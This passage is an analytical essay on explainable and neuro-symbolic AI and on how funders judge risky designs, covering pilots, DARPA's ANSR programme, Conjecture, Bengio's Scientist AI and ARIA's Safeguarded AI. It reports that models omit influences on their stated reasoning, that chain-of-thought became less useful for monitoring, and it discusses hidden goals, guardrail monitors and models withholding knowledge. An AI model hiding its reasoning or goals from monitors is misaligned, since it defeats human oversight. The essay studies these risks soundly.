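Their main concern is that a faithful explanation may be useless. Suppose a system recommends the drug sunitinib to a cancer patient. It could explain that the patient has cancer, that anti-cancer drugs treat cancer, and that sunitinib is an anti-cancer drug. Every step is true, but a doctor learns nothing about why this drug suits this patient. A more helpful explanation would be that the patient has clear cell renal carcinoma, a kidney cancer for which guidelines recommend sunitinib. A researcher developing new drugs would need an explanation of the molecular mechanisms.

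The knowledge behind an explanation also goes out of date. If the guidelines changed last month and nobody updated the system, it could faithfully report reasoning based on the old ones. Hitzler and colleagues expect this problem to get harder as knowledge bases grow, because symbolic reasoning in real time takes a lot of computation, especially when the system adapts each explanation to its reader.

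The field also lacks good benchmarks for explanations, so researchers can't easily tell whether a new method is better than an old one. Hitzler and colleagues say that future work must show that explanations improve people's decisions. DARPA's programme had already tested this for other kinds of AI and found that explanations helped only on some tasks.

### Opinions checked against later results

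Researchers have already proved far too cautious in forecasting what AI could do. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in less than three. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but it was doing so by 2026.

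Some evidence also counts against the AAAI respondents' view of symbolic techniques. Four months after AAAI published its report, two language models reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. A system therefore didn't need to be half symbolic when it answered, at least for olympiad problems. However, formal proof checkers may have contributed to the models' training, and human-level reasoning includes far more than olympiad mathematics.

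Belle and Marcus call language models "brittle and unreliable" at mathematical and symbolic reasoning, citing work from 2022. That description doesn't fit a general-purpose model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, although a model that solves a famous problem can still make careless mistakes elsewhere. Advocates of symbolic AI have also overestimated their own approach, as when Lenat expected Cyc to start teaching itself in the mid-1990s.

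The forecast about true reasons is for 2028, but the evidence so far supports the pessimists. Models still omit influences on their answers, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for monitoring. Research on individual neurons has made more progress, but it gives specialists information about parts of a model, which an ordinary user couldn't read to learn why a loan was refused.

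Capabilities arrived sooner than researchers expected, but explanations may not, because training can reward a model for correct answers even if it doesn't explain them truthfully.

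## How a design is judged before a prototype exists

Funders usually have to decide whether to support a new design before anyone can test it. They need to estimate its feasibility risk, which is the probability that researchers can't reach the goal, or can't reach it at a useful cost. Expert opinion is a poor guide, since surveys of experts badly misjudged how soon AI would solve famous mathematical problems. Funders also use several other methods, all of which have weaknesses.

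### Questions, readiness levels and past projects

DARPA assesses every proposed programme with eight questions from George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them: what the proposers are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost, how long it will take, and what mid-term and final "exams" would show success. Many similar agencies use the same list, according to The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*. ARPA-H (2024), a US agency for health research, has added a question about access for all.

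These eight questions help expose vague proposals. A team that promises "explainable AI" would have to say which opaque models it hopes to match and whether its explanations must be faithful. But the proposers answer the questions themselves, and a confident team can answer all eight even if its goal is impossible. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues had a cost estimate, a schedule and a way to measure progress for Cyc.

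NASA's technology readiness levels rate how mature a technology is, from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principle) to 9 (the technology has worked in real operation). A hybrid that adds digits in a laboratory might be at level 4, while the same design for medical diagnosis might be at level 2, a concept without a working demonstration. The scale records what engineers have shown and doesn't estimate their chance of reaching the next level, so a feasible design and an impossible one could both be at level 2.

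An impossibility proof could save a funder the whole cost of a project. The theorems about explanation length can't rule out most proposals, because they cover only completely faithful explanations and depend on a complexity that nobody can measure. They are more useful for narrowing a project's goal.

A funder can also count how often similar projects succeeded. If $s$ out of $n$ past projects reached their goal, a simple estimate of the next one's chance is

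$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

A funder can estimate a design's chance of success from the record of similar projects with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the count. Eight failures and no successes give a chance of 1 in 10. If the funder decides that only three of the eight were similar enough to count, the estimate rises to 1 in 5, because three failures are weaker evidence than eight. No fixed standard determines which projects belong in the count. Projects like Cyc had no language models to help write their rules, so their record may understate a new attempt's chances.

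### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a funder starts from an estimate of 10% and can pay for a pilot, a small test of part of the design. The pilot succeeds 80% of the time if the goal is feasible and 20% of the time if it isn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Out of 1,000 goals like this, the results would be:

| | Pilot succeeds | Pilot fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal is feasible | 80 | 20 | 100 |
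| Goal is infeasible | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A successful pilot raises the chance that the goal is feasible to 80 out of 260, or about 31%, so the goal is still more likely to be infeasible. A failed pilot lowers the chance to 20 out of 740, or about 3%.

The pilot is worth paying for only if its result could change what the funder does next. Suppose the main project costs $100 million and always succeeds if the goal is feasible. The table shows the funder's average gain, not counting the cost of the pilot.

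| Value of reaching the goal | Start the main project at once | Run the pilot and continue only if it succeeds | Most the pilot is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 million | −$70 million | −$2 million | nothing |
| $600 million | −$40 million | $22 million | $22 million |
| $1 billion | $0 | $54 million | $54 million |
| $2 billion | $100 million | $134 million | $34 million |
| $5 billion | $400 million | $374 million | nothing |

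The pilot is useful only if success would be worth between about $325 million and $3.7 billion. At $300 million, the funder should turn the project down even after a successful pilot. If success would be worth $5 billion, the 3% chance that remains after a failed pilot still justifies spending $100 million, so the funder should go ahead either way. The pilot is worth most at $1 billion, where the funder would otherwise be undecided.

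A funder learns very little from a pilot on an easy task. Suppose the pilot succeeds 95% of the time if the goal is feasible and 90% of the time if it isn't. A success raises the chance that the goal is feasible only from 10% to 10.5%, and if reaching the goal is worth $1 billion, the pilot is worth at most $4.5 million. Adding handwritten digits would be too easy a pilot for a hybrid meant to diagnose patients, since hybrids can already do it whether or not they will ever work in medicine. A pilot can also be too hard. If even a feasible design would fail it 95% of the time, the funder learns almost nothing from a failure.

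It usually makes sense to test the riskiest component first. Suppose a design needs three components to work, and their independent chances of working are 90%, 80% and 14%. The whole design then has about a 10% chance. Proving that the first component works would raise that to 11%, while proving the third would raise it to 72%. In a medical hybrid, the riskiest component might be the network that turns doctors' notes into symbols. A good pilot would check those symbols against labelled notes and then change the rules, as researchers did with the ambulance.

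Small models can serve as pilots too, but their results may not hold at larger sizes. Suppose a readable model is 1 percentage point less accurate than an opaque one at 10 million parameters and 2 points less accurate at 100 million. If each tenfold increase in size adds a point, the gap will be 5 points at 100 billion parameters. If each tenfold increase doubles the gap, it will be 16 points. A third test, at a billion parameters, would help show which pattern holds, but only if it were precise enough to distinguish a 3-point gap from a 4-point one.

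### Stages and targets in DARPA's ANSR programme

Funders often divide a project into stages and decide after each one whether to continue. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) invited proposals for hybrid systems that could run a surveillance mission in a crowded city. A soldier would choose the area, and the system would decide where to move, identify the people and objects there, and build a picture of the situation.

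| Phase | Length | What the teams have to demonstrate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 months | the riskiest components, tested separately in simulation |
| 2 | 15 months | all the components working together on whole missions |
| 3 | 15 months | a whole mission in live exercises |

Each experiment in the first phase assumes that other parts of the system already work. For example, one tests decisions about movement while assuming perfect perception. This makes it easier to tell which component failed, but it leaves out the problem of symbols that stand for the wrong things. A planner that works with perfect symbols could still fail in the second phase, when a network has to supply the symbols.

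DARPA aimed for a tenfold improvement over existing systems and a performance loss of less than 5% on scenes that differed from the training data. It estimated that existing systems recognised objects in images with about 60% accuracy. That figure can't rise tenfold, so on this measure the target would have to mean cutting the error rate from 40% to 4%. A separate group of researchers would attack the systems to check the other teams' claims, and DARPA could use the results to decide whether to keep funding the programme.

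The targets have two weaknesses for judging explainable systems. DARPA defined a trustworthy system as one that is robust, predictable and supported by evidence of its safety, so a system could meet both numerical targets without explaining anything faithfully. The baselines also date from 2022, and opaque models have improved so much since then that a tenfold improvement on a 2022 system might not be impressive now.

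Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) traces the programme's funding to the 2023 budget year, and DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selected teams in September 2023. Three full phases starting then would end in about September 2027. The research institute SRI, one of the participants, lists its share as $5.4 million in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

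### Cognitive Emulation

Some designs for readable systems began without a working prototype. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a plan by Conjecture, an AI company in London, to build systems that follow the same reasoning steps as people. Engineers would break a task into explicit steps and give each step to ordinary software or to a small model trained for it. They would use language models sparingly and keep a person involved. A user could then read the steps, find the one that went wrong and change it.

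The riskiest assumption is that people can write down how they reason. Cyc's engineers had to turn experts' shortcuts into special-purpose modules one at a time. Much of an expert's skill, such as a doctor's sense that a patient looks unwell, may also be hard to put into words. If engineers use a neural network for such a step, that step becomes opaque again. The design limits this problem by giving each model a small task, but the final answer can still depend on the result of one such task.

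Sutton's argument also applies, since general methods may overtake a system built from human reasoning steps. Conjecture accepted that its systems would be less powerful than the superintelligent models other companies were pursuing, and regarded this limit as a safety feature. Accepting the limit makes the goal easier to reach, but it means giving up on matching the best opaque models.

In 2023, Conjecture said it was building the system and invited readers to request a demonstration. Its introduction gives no measurements of performance or faithfulness, so it is evidence that Conjecture had a plan but not that the plan was feasible.

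### Scientist AI

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design. Its main component is the Predictor, a neural network that reads a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

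Before training, a program would rewrite most of the data as records of who said what. If someone wrote that red is the best colour, the record would state only that this person wrote it. The program would record measurements, proofs and the results of running code as plain facts. To explain why someone made a claim, the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues intend this to teach the Predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

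A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "there will be a storm tonight". If the Predictor gives the storm a probability of 0.3, and gives the closure 0.9 with a storm and 0.1 without one, the answer is

$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34.$$

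(These numbers are invented.) The user can see that the answer depends mainly on the storm and can change it to 0.9 if the storm arrives. As with the digit-adding hybrid, the explanation shows how the probabilities combine but not how the network produced them.

Training would penalise the Predictor if its direct answer disagreed with this calculation, so the stated reasons would have to support the conclusion. But agreement alone doesn't make an explanation true, because a storm probability of 0.6, with a 0.5 chance of closure in a storm, would also give 0.34. Those probabilities would also have to fit the rest of the data, which rules out many false explanations but perhaps not all.

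The riskiest assumption for explanations is that the Predictor will learn the difference between "X is true" and "people say X". In most subjects, nearly all the data are things people said. Bengio and colleagues assume that the truth will usually be the simplest explanation of what many sources claim, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to test this. A mistake repeated in thousands of textbooks would be a hard case, because the simplest explanation for the repetition would seem to be that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues also give only requirements for the program that rewrites the data, not a finished method.

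### What the safety result proves

The system would also use the Predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it would compare the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a 30% chance that releasing its answer would cause harm. If the chance without the answer were 1%, the answer would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, and the system would withhold it.

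Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of the harm by more than an allowed amount even with this guardrail. Their main theorem sorts all possible Predictors into groups with similar training error and states that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in a group. If at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous before training, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof applies the limit to each group and averages over the groups. The hard part is showing that both numbers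 are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either of them directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A network uses the same weights for every message, so a single flaw, such as underestimating slow psychological harm, could cause all the mistakes. If the mistakes always occurred together, the share would be 1%.

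The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small depends on how the Predictor learns. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training on fixed data, without feedback from what happens after an answer, never rewards the Predictor for this behaviour. Such training could still make dangerous Predictors more common by accident if they shared some feature that it does reward.

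The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. It also assumes that many acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk. If each answer could raise the odds of harm by 1%, then 500 answers could raise them about 145-fold. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a limit for all the answers together, but a real system would still need a way to enforce it.

They propose an experiment that could refute their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed them. This is a good pilot by the standards of the worked example, since it tests a doubtful assumption before anyone builds the whole system.

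### Objections to Scientist AI and its present state

Some critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system that forms hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* expects the design to fail in the same kinds of ways as AI agents.

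Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal could cause serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of false predictions, which their theorem is meant to make unlikely. They accept that the network may hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved how to get a model to reveal what it knows. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made the more limited claim that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

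Other critics, according to the interviewer Wiblin, argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because opaque models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design only requires changing the training objective and how engineers process the data. If so, LawZero could reuse much of the existing technology, but it would still need enough computing power to train a competitive model.

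LawZero's resources have grown quickly. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing power for training and evaluating the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reported that the money would help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, and describes the safety case as a formal argument that rests on assumptions. The accuracy claim is still a prediction because there is no full-scale system to test it on.

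### Safeguarded AI

The UK research agency ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical safety guarantees. In the original plan, people would describe part of the world and their safety requirements in formal language, and AI would have to prove that its proposals met those requirements. A "gatekeeper" would let through only proposals with a valid proof.

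A proof that a power grid is stable might rely on a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. If the number keeps falling until the grid reaches its normal state, the grid is stable. Such functions can be very hard to find but much easier to check, so a neural network can search for one and a small, trusted program can verify it. People can then rely on the guarantee without trusting the network.

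This kind of guarantee doesn't necessarily explain much. If the function is itself a neural network, people may know that the grid is stable without understanding why.

The riskiest assumption is that the formal model and requirements match the real world. If a model of a power grid leaves out falling trees, a proof based on it gives no protection against them. In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking these assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

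ARIA had planned to spend £18 million on a team that would train specialised AI for this work. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the competition to choose the team. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected.

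The decision to stop did not follow a rule set in advance. Dalrymple said stopping so late hadn't occurred to him until a colleague suggested it. Stopping rules usually cover research that fails, but this project might have succeeded at something nobody needed any more. A funder working on explainable AI should also decide in advance what to do if opaque models overtake the project.

ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who later replaced Dalrymple, published a revised plan in May 2026 that dropped the aim of building agreement on gatekeepers, because timely international consensus had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier DARPA programme had shown that formally verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people on board, but the proofs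 took too much work for widespread use.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million between them, that will test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. ARIA reviews further applications every quarter and says it may fund none of them. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its new goal looks easier to reach than the original but is further from an AI system that can explain its own reasoning.

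### Standalone world models

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, has proposed separating a system's knowledge from any agent that acts on it. A program would learn a model of the world and write it in a symbolic language, organised so that people could find and read the parts they need. The model would have to include knowledge as advanced as how to read neural networks or make powerful AI safe, or help people work it out. Reading it should be like studying a huge codebase and a textbook of new physics.

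The riskiest assumption is that such knowledge divides into parts that people can understand separately. When a critic cited Legg's theorem against the proposal, Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is complex too, but easy to use because it is well organised. However, the people who organised Wikipedia already understood its subjects. A program would have to find an equally useful organisation for knowledge that nobody has yet.

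The proposal began as a research agenda without a prototype, so its chance of success is especially hard to estimate. A useful pilot would give the program data from a field that people understand but withhold their theories. Researchers could then check whether the program wrote down something like those theories, and whether readers who hadn't studied the field could use what it wrote to solve new problems. Part of cell biology would be a more informative test than known physics with a few short equations, which would be easy.

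### Funding a goal that may be infeasible

A project can be worth funding even if it will probably miss its main goal. In the worked example, starting at once on a goal worth $600 million loses $40 million on average. If a failed project left behind tools worth $50 million, the average would become a gain of $5 million. Safeguarded AI's software for checking proofs could be valuable on its own, and its developers release it openly by default. A funder can make it more likely that a failed project leaves something useful by paying first for parts that other projects could use, such as labelled tests of whether explanations are faithful.

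Testing first also takes time, and opaque models keep improving while the pilot runs. Suppose reaching the goal is worth $2 billion now but loses 20% of its value during a one-year pilot because people come to rely on other systems. The average gain from running the pilot first then falls from $134 million to $102 million, only $2 million more than the average gain from starting at once. Starting the main project alongside the pilot could save time, but the funder would lose some of the money if the pilot failed.

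The greatest danger may be a project that only seems to succeed. In the worked example, 180 of the 260 successful pilots (69%) had infeasible goals. If people took each success as proof that the system's explanations were reliable, they would usually be wrong. A hospital or court might then skip the independent checks it would make on a system it knew to be opaque.

Funders can reduce this danger by having people who don't depend on the project for money test explanations separately from answers. The testers could, for example, plant hints in a system's inputs, as researchers did with chains of thought. They should also publish the pass mark before the test, because a team that has spent years on a design will find it easy to argue afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.
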